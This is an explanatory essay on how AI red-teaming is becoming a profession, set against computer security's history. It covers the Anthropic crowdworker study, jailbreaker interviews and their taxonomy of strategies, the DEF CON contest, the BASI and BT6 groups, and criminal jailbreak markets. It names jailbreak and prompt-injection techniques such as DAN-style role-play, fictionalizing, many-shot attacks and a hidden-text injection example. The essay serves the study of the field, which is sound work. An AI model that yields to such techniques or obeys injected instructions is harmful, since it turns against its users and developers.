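# AI red-teaming as a profession, compared with the path computer security took

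## How computer security became a profession, and the terms used here

AI red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a product built on one, for security flaws and harmful behavior. Testers try to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, reveal another customer's data or act against the person using it, so that the developer can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. Some testers are employees of AI companies. Others work on contract, compete for prizes, or test for fun in their spare time.

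AI red-teaming took its name and part of its method from computer security, where a similar group of people had turned a hobby into an occupation a generation earlier. In the 1980s the public knew hackers mainly as criminals. By 2022 companies employed them, paid outsiders for reporting flaws and looked for certificates on job applications. That history offers a way to judge how far AI red-teaming has developed as a profession.

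### The red team

A red team is a group authorized to act as an adversary to find weaknesses in a system. Authorization distinguishes it from a real intruder, who may do exactly the same things.

The term "red team" comes from the American military. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of AI testers, traces it to war games in which some of a force's own members played the enemy and probed its defenses. Red stood for the enemy, the Soviet Union, and blue for the United States. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran such simulations for the government during the Cold War. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s.

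*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives an older origin, the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century. Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, in *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, date the games to 1812 and add that blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. If they are right, the colors are a century older than the Soviet Union, though that would not show that anyone used the term "red team" before the Americans did.

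The move to computers is harder to date. Pendleton and his co-authors credit the National Security Agency with the first such teams, which tested classified systems in the 1980s, but their only source for this is an online article from 2023. The agency certainly played the attacker in June 1997, in a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the department set up formal red team units to challenge accepted assumptions as much as to test defenses.

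Security people still recognize that wider job when they distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing. A penetration tester searches a given target systematically for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A red team examines the whole organization, including its people and procedures, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025). One security practitioner told the researchers that his work as a red-teamer had been to tell clients they needed a risk assessment, and had not included attacking models.

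AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from security and mostly used it for something narrower. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, observed in 2023 that red-teaming a language model had come to mean typing prompts until the model misbehaved, which is closer to stress-testing software than to simulating an attack on it. Testing only with prompts also leaves out theft of the model and poisoning of its training data. In another respect, the AI meaning is broader. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the flaws that AI red teams should look for included harmful or discriminatory outputs, which security teams would not normally test for. The next administration rescinded the order, but the broad meaning remained in use, which irritates some people. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that when testers take on fairness or ethics, his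 fellow practitioners say it is "not really red-teaming".

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on red teams in computer security. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the security papers did. The AI papers did not report several stages that are routine in security, including preparing for an engagement and scanning the target. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, since much of that work stays private, but these differences support the paper's position that AI red-teaming is a specialized branch of the older practice and that each side lacks skills the other has. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) is more cautious. Writers still differ on whether to hyphenate the term, and the paper calls its meaning fuzzy because the organizations and habits around it are still forming.

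### Attacks, reports and promises

A flaw is any condition or behavior of an AI system that violates a stated or implied safety, security or use policy. The term is broader than "bug" because a model can run exactly as its engineers built it and still write something they forbid.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. For example, if a homework assistant refuses to write finished essays, a pupil might get one anyway by asking for a prop in a school play. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests rather than just one. The school-play pretext would be universal if it also unlocked test answers, rude jokes and whatever else the assistant refuses. Jailbreaks are usually plain sentences, as CSET points out, and they need no access to the model's inner workings, so a person without technical training can find one.

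The victim of a prompt injection is the user, who in a jailbreak is the attacker. Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, which hijack what the model does for its user. For example, a recipe site might carry invisible text that tells any AI assistant to recommend the site's own flour, so a user who wanted a summary of the recipe gets an advertisement.

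A model can give different answers to the same input, so testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. Three successes in twenty attempts, for example, is a rate of 15 percent.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed delay. For example, a tester who finds that a shop's chatbot reveals other people's orders would tell the shop first and publish some weeks later. A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet its rules. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that good-faith testers will not face lawsuits, prosecution or a ban for their testing. It matters most to testers nobody hired, since employees and contractors already have permission. A third-party evaluator is an outside organization that tests a developer's models,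 whether or not the developer pays for the work.

### From hobby to workforce, 1980s to 2022

The hackers of the 1980s were hobbyists who broke into computer networks and swapped what they learned. Singh and colleagues recount that governments and the press portrayed them as criminals seeking gain or mischief. In the 1990s, an argument over "hats" divided hackers. White hats worked openly with companies and governments, black hats kept their methods within the underground, and gray hats published what they found to force repairs.

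The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, already processed reports of weaknesses and issued advisories, but many readers found the advisories vague. On November 5, 1993, Scott Chasin opened Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish the full details of a vulnerability. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, found that people writing from NASA addresses were soon talking there with hackers writing from domains such as crimelab.com. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that attackers already knew the methods, so secrecy hurt only the administrators who had to defend their machines. Opponents replied that the list helped attackers and that pressing vendors in this way came close to extortion. Coordinated disclosure, in which a vulnerability is reported privately and published after a delay, is a compromise between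 those positions.

Microsoft was hackers' favorite target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft denied that the tool exposed a security flaw. That summer Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's harshest critics, and one of the critics later said he had nearly walked out. The next year the US Senate invited the hacker group L0pht to testify on computer security. Around 2000 L0pht became part of the security company @stake. Microsoft declared security its highest priority in 2002 and later hired hackers, including Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake.

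Certificates spread along with the jobs, and by 2013 the US Defense Department required staff who protected its information systems to hold one, the CISSP. In the early 2010s, bug bounties at Google and Facebook made outside testing a routine part of the business. Until then, most companies were more likely to threaten a hacker than to pay one. Legal protection came last, in 2022, when the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the federal anti-hacking law.

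In *Wearing Many Hats*, the longer report behind their article, Goerzen and Coleman attribute the hackers' success partly to the hackers' own efforts. The hackers worked out norms for publishing vulnerabilities and remade their public image with stunts, friendly journalists and the talk of hats. Goerzen and Coleman also acknowledge luck, since the dotcom boom, fear of computer failures in the year 2000 and then the September 11 attacks all brought money into security just as the hackers became respectable. Both explanations are plausible, but a history based on dozens of interviews and old mailing lists cannot show how much each contributed.

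Not everyone in the underground moved into legitimate security work. Singh and colleagues list four routes out: a company job, freelance or consulting work, crime under a false identity, and a double life that combined legitimate work with illegal activity. *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024) describes an "anti-security" current of the late 1990s whose members saw the new industry as a threat because it hired away their peers and fixed the vulnerabilities they wanted to exploit.

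### What makes a profession

In everyday speech, a profession is any paid occupation that takes long training. Sociologists of work use the word more strictly, for an occupation that has gained control over its own work, so that its members decide what newcomers must know, who may practice and whom to expel.

The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013) asked whether security met a standard of this kind. One of its chapters, the National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*, gives six marks of a professional, which the committee took from speakers at its workshops:

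- a test of knowledge or performance
- completed study of the field's intellectual basis
- a sustained period of work under a mentor
- continuing education
- a license from a formal authority
- ethical standards with enforcement, up to removal from the profession

A field with all six marks will almost certainly be considered a profession, though a field can lack some and still qualify. By 2013, security had tests, degrees and codes of ethics, but it had no general license to practice, which also weakened the sixth mark. A certifying body can withdraw a certificate from a member who breaks its code, but that person can go on working, and people who never held a certificate have none to lose. The committee concluded that the occupations within security had "not yet sufficiently crystallized into specific professions", and that the field was too varied to treat as a single profession.

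It also thought a broad license premature, for a reason that applies at least as strongly to AI. A licensed civil engineer can state with some certainty that a bridge will stand under given conditions. Nobody could say the same of software, which, unlike a bridge, faces opponents who study it for weak points. Workshop participants also told the National Research Council that some of the most talented people in the field had no formal training or certificate and might refuse to get one just to qualify for a job. The committee therefore advised professionalizing an occupation only where its knowledge, roles and ethical standards were stable and there was credible evidence of a problem with the existing workforce.

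Singapore has gone further than most countries by licensing businesses and individuals who sell penetration testing or the outsourced monitoring of clients' networks, which it has done since April 11, 2022. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022), the government began with these two services because their providers get deep access to clients' systems. After a six-month transition, anyone who sold them without a license risked a fine of up to 50,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. The agency's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) extended the license from two years to five and gave holders until the end of 2026 to obtain a security certification. Because that certification covers the provider's own cyber hygiene and not its testers' ability to find weaknesses,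 the license still doesn't certify professional skill as a doctor's or an engineer's does.

### Seven things to look for

Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, wrote on his blog robtlee73 that AI security is roughly where computer security was in 1997. He estimates that security took fifteen to twenty years to develop a workforce structure after the technology arrived, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI security is a new field or an extension of the old one. His comparison is an insider's impression, and his employer sells security training. Comparing the parts of the profession separately is more informative than choosing a single date, because they matured at different times. Consultancies came before large bounty programs, and both came years before prosecutors changed their policy.

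- Paid work. Hackers moved into salaried jobs and consultancies. What counts is whether people can make a living from testing, since an occasional prize supports a hobby.
- Legal protection. Someone whom no company invited should be able to test in good faith without fear of a lawsuit, a prosecution or the loss of an account.
- Shared methods and tools. Security testers can draw on common procedures and software, so that one team can repeat and check another's work.
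- Disclosure routes. A finder needs to know where to send a report, and the recipient needs a way to pass it to everyone affected. Security built coordination centers and a common catalog of known vulnerabilities (CVE) for this.
- Credentials and ethics codes. These help an employer who cannot judge skill directly, and they give clients some assurance about conduct. They also shut out capable people who lack them.
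- Independence from the client. Testers who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to go easy on it. Security is an imperfect model here, because clients commonly choose and pay their own testers. Singapore's license conditions forbid a provider to act against its customer's interests, which protects the customer and does little for a public that relies on the result.
- Tolerable working conditions. Security did poorly on this count too. Data & Society's *Bounty everything* (2022), a study of the working lives of bounty hunters, describes them as gig workers who bear the risks and insecurity of the arrangement while companies depend on them to find faults.

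## 2018 to August 2023: company red teams, hired crowds and the first chatbot jailbreakers

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, called it the industry's first in a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. Microsoft claims more narrowly on its security site that the team was one of the first to cover both security and "responsible AI", a label for concerns such as fairness and harmful content.

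### Company teams before chatbots

Susanna Ray, who writes for Microsoft's news site, reports that the company first staffed the team with cybersecurity experts, following the traditional model. In an August 2023 statement, Microsoft described the 2018 group as "interdisciplinary experts", but that description fits the later team better.

Their methods came from adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make a model fail. An attacker can calculate changes to a picture's pixels, too small for a person to notice, that make an image recognizer return the wrong label. In the case Siva Kumar mentions, researchers got a system to label a panda as a gibbon. People in industry dismissed this, he recalls, because they did not think the problem applied to their own products. His team set out to show that it did, and published its procedures, its software and a classification of the failures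 it had found.

A red-team project at Microsoft or Google typically took between one and a half and three months, according to Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022). A board of Microsoft executives oversaw the company's red team, which examined each system from several angles, including the open-source software it relied on. Neither company would say what share of its AI projects went to the red team or how it chose them.

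Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Microsoft's team got early access to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4. Siva Kumar writes that the team's tools, procedures and classification of failures did not work on it, and that the team had to start over. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of early jailbreakers, reports a similar experience from a member of a company team. The study withheld his employer's name, so this may have been the same team. His team had used an academic framework for attacking models and now had to ask what tools to use "when the output is no longer a number, but text". Someone has to read a paragraph to decide whether it is harmful, whereas a program can check whether a label has changed. The team ended up trying things and keeping what worked, as people on Twitter were doing.

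The likely attackers had changed too. Security teams were used to criminals and foreign governments, and Siva Kumar added children with "a creative potty mouth" and adults with no technical skill. Some failures involved no attacker, such as when a distressed user gets bad medical advice. By 2025, his team had tested more than 100 generative AI applications. Together, its members spoke 17 languages, and they included specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology.

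### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hired 324 people in the United States who had no special training. It recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, which was California's minimum wage. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. Together they produced 38,961 attacks, compared with about 5,000 in an earlier collection of the same kind.

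Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something offensive or harmful, on a topic of the worker's choice. At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, after which the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned workers at random to one of twelve models without telling them which. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four types:

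- a plain language model with no safety measure
- the same model with a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model with "rejection sampling", which drafted 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model that had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant training it to earn high marks from the scoring model

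The scoring model had itself learned from workers' choices between pairs of replies.

The example conversations made no discernible difference, although they had worked well in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts. Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection, partly because those models tended to give evasive answers. The main finding was that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types were about as vulnerable at 52 billion parameters as at 2.7 billion.

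The evidence for that finding is weaker than it first appears. The trend shows up in the scoring model's ratings, but RLHF had trained the models to get high ratings from that same scoring model. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size, and overall they rated about 35 percent of their attacks as successful. People also disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations, and agreement between them and the original attackers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure and leaving out the attackers raised it only to 0.55.

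At Microsoft, Siva Kumar found the opposite. Larger models were easier to jailbreak, he said, because RLHF had made them more inclined to follow instructions, including an attacker's. He gives no figures, and his team used other models and other attacks, so the two claims could both be true. Informal tests by Anthropic's own staff support his explanation. The staff got harmful text from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, which exploited its helpfulness. The crowdworkers' data did not contain that type of attack.

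The crowd had other weaknesses. About 50 people produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, and some workers were far more effective than others. Because workers were paid per task, which rewarded speed, some reused one sentence pattern and changed only a word or two. Others asked for bomb-making instructions, and the researchers doubted that they could tell whether the answers were correct. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious software, although the models had learned some programming. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in organizations with specialist knowledge. OpenAI had already chosen testers for its image generator, DALL-E 2, by field of expertise.

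Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they had worked in isolation. They listed questions they thought the field should settle together, including who should do the testing, how to protect the testers and what counts as a successful attack. They also pointed out that companies have good reason to keep red-team results private, since the results can be embarrassing, but Anthropic published its data. Few outsiders could have collected such data themselves, because the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000 and the researchers estimated the full cost, with engineering and computing, at ten times that or more. The models were research systems that could only chat, and none of the success rates describes a model in use today.

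### ChatGPT and DAN

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. According to Inie and colleagues, public accounts of failures appeared within hours each time a large technology company released a new language model. Nobody had hired these testers. They needed no mathematics or code, unlike the people who had fooled image recognizers, and anyone who could read could judge the result.

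One well-known jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Users pasted in a ready-made prompt that asked ChatGPT to answer as a character with no restrictions. It spread in several versions among people who didn't need to know why it worked. Siva Kumar writes that when his team searched jailbreak forums on Reddit, Discord, 4chan and X, DAN was "rampant". The team found no adversarial suffixes there, the computer-generated strings that researchers use to get past a model's filters. These look like gibberish to most people, but a forum user could read DAN, change a line and post the new version.

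Jailbreaking became a social game. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed challenged friends and family to get a model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. A blogger who collected jailbreaks from Twitter recalled one complaint, from someone who felt the blogger was spreading the craze by writing about it and wished he hadn't.

AI developers read the same posts. Companies urgently needed red-teamers of their own, and they used a few prolific users' accounts as reference works. Developers closed many of the holes because people had shared them so openly, but the openness also helped anyone who wanted to misuse a flaw, as full disclosure on Bugtraq had in the 1990s. By 2023, researchers had taken 78 jailbreaks from a single website and sorted them into ten patterns. Some members of the communities that grew up around such collections later tested models for pay.

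### The interviews

Inie and her co-authors interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached those who posted most about attacking language models, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped when further interviews added little. During the calls, they also asked interviewees to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. The recordings came to almost 27 hours. They published the peer-reviewed version in January 2025.

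The interviewees included professors, students, software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked at Microsoft, Google or Scale AI, and a few interviewees already belonged to company red teams. They had no common name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others spoke of alchemy, scrying or spellcasting. The researchers chose the term "LLM red teaming" only afterwards. They defined it as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits, done as a group effort by people who often could not explain why an attack worked.

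Most of them did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one of them asked. Others were worried, including the blogger, who wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive did not have his company's models under control. Social media attention was another reward, and one interviewee said about 100,000 people had seen one of his tweets. The professionals were paid, and at least one amateur hoped to join them: "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

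A small professional network already existed. One interviewee thought the active core on Twitter was a dozen people at most, but professional red-teamers from different employers also had an invitation-only Slack group. Working habits were much looser than in the company projects of a year earlier. Most amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Many kept disorganized notes or relied on memory, and thought they should do better.

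The researchers drew up a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five groups from the interviews. One technique, using a marker that signals the end of a text, counts twice because it appears under two strategies.

| Group | Strategies | Techniques | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding, prompt injection, style | 15 | Puts a request in code or a cipher, tries to override the developer's instructions, or adjusts the wording |
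| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning | 5 | Distracts the model, asks for slightly more each time, or uses innocent-looking questions to expose bias |
| Possible worlds | Emulation, world building | 3 | Describes an imaginary computer or society where the usual rules do not apply |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genre, re-storying, role-play | 7 | Asks for forbidden content as a poem, a game or the words of a character such as DAN |
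| Stratagems | Scattershot, meta-prompting | 5 | Repeats a request until the answer changes, or asks the model for help in attacking it |

The interviewees also used "prompt injection" for a user's own attempt to override what the developer had told the model.

Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as saying that traditional cybersecurity experts had "very little advantage" in attacking the new models. This was her impression. She and her co-authors did not compare people with and without security training or count anyone's successes. Other evidence supports her in part. The company team that went back to copying Twitter users had plenty of expertise. In a later experiment with 92 people, which Inie and colleagues cite, users without computing training could jailbreak models effectively. But people who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to do better, so some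 kind of experience did help. Siva Kumar maintains that traditional security exploits "still rule" when testing AI systems. Security training seems to have helped little with jailbreaking models, but considerably more with attacking the software around them.

The interviews are a good record of how a group of early, visible practitioners worked, from a time when hardly anyone else was asking them. But because the interviewees were enthusiasts who posted in public, the study cannot show how many people were jailbreaking chatbots, what most of them wanted or how often they succeeded. People who kept their methods secret, whether to sell them or to use them, were unlikely to be in the sample. The finding that red-teamers meant no harm is therefore partly a result of whom the researchers approached. The researchers acknowledge that an interviewee would have been unlikely to confess to a crime,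 and they made the absence of malice part of their definition of red-teaming. The study also offers little evidence about women in the field, because the researchers approached twelve people who were not men and only four agreed to talk. One interviewee helped analyze the transcripts, which added expert knowledge but made the analysis less independent.

Most of the specific attacks are now obsolete. Interviewees saw techniques stop working from week to week during the study, and Inie told Dolan that new models tend to make older attacks useless, although she thought the general strategies had lasted well. Prompt injection persisted, though one interviewee had wondered whether it had come and gone within 2022. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, included it in its 2023 list for language models.

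Newer models can also be attacked in more ways. By 2025, Siva Kumar's team was seeing harmful instructions hidden in images and speech, and jailbreaks that made a system delete database tables. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*, Anthropic found that models able to handle longer conversations were vulnerable to a new attack, "many-shot jailbreaking", which fills the conversation with examples of the forbidden behavior.

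### The contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organized a public jailbreaking contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House supported the contest, and *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a post by an official in the White House science office, described it as the first public event of its kind.

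*More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organizers' press release on Business Wire, reports 2,244 participants, which works out at about 74 messages each over two and a half days. They tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI on a platform built by Scale AI. The participants included 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states.

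The format came from hacking competitions, in which players pick challenges from a board and score points for solving them. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the challenges covered privacy, harm to society and the reliability of information. Players could try to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a math problem, reveal a fake credit card number or claim to be a licensed therapist.

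CyberScoop reported that the contest had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and shown how hard it would be to build an AI red-teaming industry. A crowd can produce many conversations in a weekend, but someone then has to decide which ones reveal a real flaw. Anthropic's reviewers had already found that difficult with 1,000 conversations.

People disagreed about whether the participants were red-teaming at all. CSET compared prompt contests to stress-testing software and noted that some of the organizers admitted the term "red-teaming" was ambiguous. It pointed out that the red teams at Google and Nvidia did much more than write prompts. Google's team also tried to steal a model or plant a hidden trigger in it, and Nvidia's looked for weaknesses throughout the development process. CSET thought the contest was a good way to educate the public and hoped that a future one would allow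 actual hacking.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence and helped organize the contest, defended it on different grounds, telling ITPro Today that public exercises bring in a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional red team. That is a fair argument for what the contest tested, because a model's bias or false confidence can show up in an ordinary conversation, and 2,244 people will think of questions that a small team of engineers would not. But CSET's objection that prompts alone leave out theft and tampering still applies. If a company presents such a contest as a full red-team exercise, its customers may think that someone has checked for those too.

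*To Err is AI* (2024) describes the next DEF CON contest, in August 2024, where 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win a cash bounty, they had to show that the model's documentation needed to disclose a problem, which took more than a successful prompt. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the added rigor, but CSET's researchers still wanted to know whether AI companies themselves were relying mostly on prompts.

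## 2023 to 2026: from jailbreak forums to paid contracts

In May 2023, three months before the DEF CON contest, a jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator opened a Discord server called BASI PROMPT1NG. A year later, VentureBeat (2024) asked Pliny whether jailbreaking brought in any money, and Pliny replied, "At the moment I do contract work, including some red teaming." Pliny had never jailbroken anything before language models, and gave the interview on condition of staying pseudonymous.

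### BASI and BT6

The server's first members were a few Twitter friends who had found Pliny through early posts about attacking prompts. They challenged each other to extract the hidden instructions from custom versions of ChatGPT, and made up red-teaming games. Pliny told VentureBeat that the aims were to teach people about jailbreaking, advance red-teaming research and eventually help bring about a benevolent superintelligence. The dates in the interview do not quite fit, because Pliny claimed to have started jailbreaking about nine months before the interview, which would be after the server opened.

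Pliny became known for speed. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and about four hours later Pliny posted a jailbreak that made the model write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose X-rays. According to VentureBeat, anyone could paste the text into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. Pliny maintained that no company had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would make it work again. AI companies had warned Pliny but never banned the account, and those that got in touch had been "quite impressed".

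The BASI Discord server had 40,000 members by the time of *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Pliny and the server's co-founder John V. Joining takes a few clicks, so membership is a better measure of public interest than of how many people can break a model. Pliny also led BT6, a group of 28 "operators" who had joined in two cohorts after checks on their skill and integrity.

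Pliny and John V wanted their work in the open. Pliny published jailbreak templates for anyone to use. BT6's rule was to refuse any project whose data it could not release, and they turned down work for companies on those grounds. Pliny also sat out a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic after a dispute that, by the jailbreakers' account, involved interface bugs, faulty judging, shifting goals and a demand that the data be open.

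BT6 presents itself differently on its own website, where it offers services to "frontier labs, enterprises, and governments" and promises "total discretion". The group says it has worked for several leading AI laboratories and for companies whose products reach more than a billion users, but it names none of them. It also claims 27 active operators, more than 160 years of combined experience and more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities, but gives buyers no way to check these figures. The experience averages about six years per operator. Much of it was probably in other fields, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022 and the group's services also include penetration testing and attacks on networks.

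BT6 can be both open and discreet if it publishes its techniques and keeps quiet about its clients. That doesn't work when a client wants the flaw itself kept secret, and neither the interview nor the website covers what BT6 does in that case.

The group's beliefs also fit poorly with its business. Pliny and John V told Latent Space that guardrails are "security theater", because open models with fewer restrictions are never far behind the closed ones. They thought the real safety work had to happen in the physical world. In a 2024 interview, Pliny had called jailbreaking a way of "liberating the AI" and dismissed content filters as mostly fruitless. AI companies, however, usually pay for jailbreaks to improve those filters. Pliny gave a more conventional defense in the same interview, saying that responsible red-teaming was the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching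 them in time.

VentureBeat compared AI jailbreaking to iPhone jailbreaking, in which amateurs removed Apple's restrictions soon after each release. That comparison explains AI jailbreakers' ideology better than Bugtraq does, because iPhone jailbreakers wanted the restrictions gone and had no reason to want the flaws fixed.

Pliny and John V also said it was obvious to hackers, years before academics "discovered" it, that a model will give way over several turns of conversation. Interviews by Inie and colleagues partly support this, since jailbreakers were already describing in the winter of 2022 to 2023 how they asked for slightly more each time. If hobbyists do learn such things first, a company that reads only published research will find out late.

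Pliny has also received funding outside client work. On June 26, 2025, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced eight grants from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, including one to Pliny for "researching AI system boundaries and prompt engineering techniques". The firm described the money as a grant, not an investment. It did not state the amount, publicly ask for a particular result or claim rights to any results. This arrangement is easier than a confidential contract for someone who wants to publish everything.

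### Working for the laboratories

In 2023 OpenAI invited outsiders to apply to its Red Teaming Network by December 1. It had previously brought in experts separately for each model, and the network gave it a standing list of people to call on. Cybersecurity was one of 26 fields of interest the company listed, along with chemistry, child safety, law and linguistics. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with language models. OpenAI looked for expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest, and it favored people who spoke more than one language or came from groups and regions the industry usually overlooks.

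Few people could have made a living from the work. A member might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI chose testers for each project and told them not to expect work on every model. It paid for time spent on projects but did not publish a rate.

Members did this testing under a nondisclosure agreement, and some of it could stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their other research and discuss general methods with each other. OpenAI noted that it had published many earlier findings in its system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. The announcement does not specify who legally owns a finding, but the agreement lets OpenAI decide whether and when to make it public.

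These terms suited a chemist with a university post better than a Discord regular whose only qualification was a run of successful jailbreaks. Anyone who shared BT6's views on open data would also have found them hard to accept. OpenAI kept similar terms two years later when it looked for biological risks through its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). The company invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and considered new applicants. Its confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding.

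Such agreements also have critics outside the jailbreaking scene. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that most existing routes for reporting a jailbreak require overly broad confidentiality, and that developers grade the reports themselves by criteria outsiders cannot see. Testers under these terms don't control the finding or how the public judges its severity.

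Some testers are employees. OpenAI's job advertisement *Red Team Specialist Cyber* lists keeping the company's information confidential among the duties. Such an employee has a steadier income than a network member, and their findings stay inside the company unless OpenAI decides to share them.

### Contractors, crowds and contest winners

AI companies also get testers through intermediaries. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce of hired professionals, outsourced contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers. These groups differ in how they earn money, how much they need to know and how close they are to the organization that wants the testing.

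The contractors work through business process outsourcing firms, which take on tasks that other companies would rather not staff themselves. The firms pay them by the hour or by the task, and they usually follow structured guidelines. They answer to the outsourcing firm, which answers to the AI company, and they produce batches of attacks that fit the instructions. BT6's clients, by contrast, pay it to think of attacks that they haven't thought of themselves.

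According to Zhang and colleagues, crowdworkers, like those in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, tend to start with less expertise but can gain it as they work. The 2023 DEF CON contest relied on volunteers, who work unpaid, out of interest or to learn.

Zhang and colleagues do not name any outsourcing firms, count the workers or discuss who owns the results. Earlier interviews by Inie and colleagues included at least one jailbreaker employed by Scale AI, which sells data-labeling work to AI developers. Anthropic published the attacks that its crowdworkers wrote, but a company that buys attacks through an outsourcing firm has no particular reason to do the same, and the worker is unlikely to have a say in the decision.

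A contest result can help an outsider get better work. Valen Tagliabue studied psychology and cognitive science, did well in jailbreaking contests and has worked with AI laboratories, according to LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek article that draws on a Guardian interview. The article does not establish that the contests led to the laboratory work. Still, a company hiring a self-taught tester has little other evidence of skill, and a high ranking in a contest such as those run by the company Gray Swan is better evidence than the tester's own word.

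### The criminal market

Other jailbreakers sold to criminals. Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe online platforms, published research on this trade in 2026. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, its author, Ryan Aliapoulios, described a former niche interest that now had its own division of labor:

- On 4chan, people come across jailbreaks and the tools for making them.
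- On Discord, they develop jailbreaks together.
- On Telegram, sellers find customers.
- On X, they advertise, often with links to Discord.

Aliapoulios cautioned that his account of X was more a subjective interpretation than a result from data.

The list describes websites better than it describes people. BASI is also on Discord, and IT Brew does not connect it with crime. When members of a server improve a jailbreak together, outsiders can't easily tell whether they mean to report it, sell it or show it off. Breaking an AI company's rules can also be legal, which makes the criminals harder to identify.

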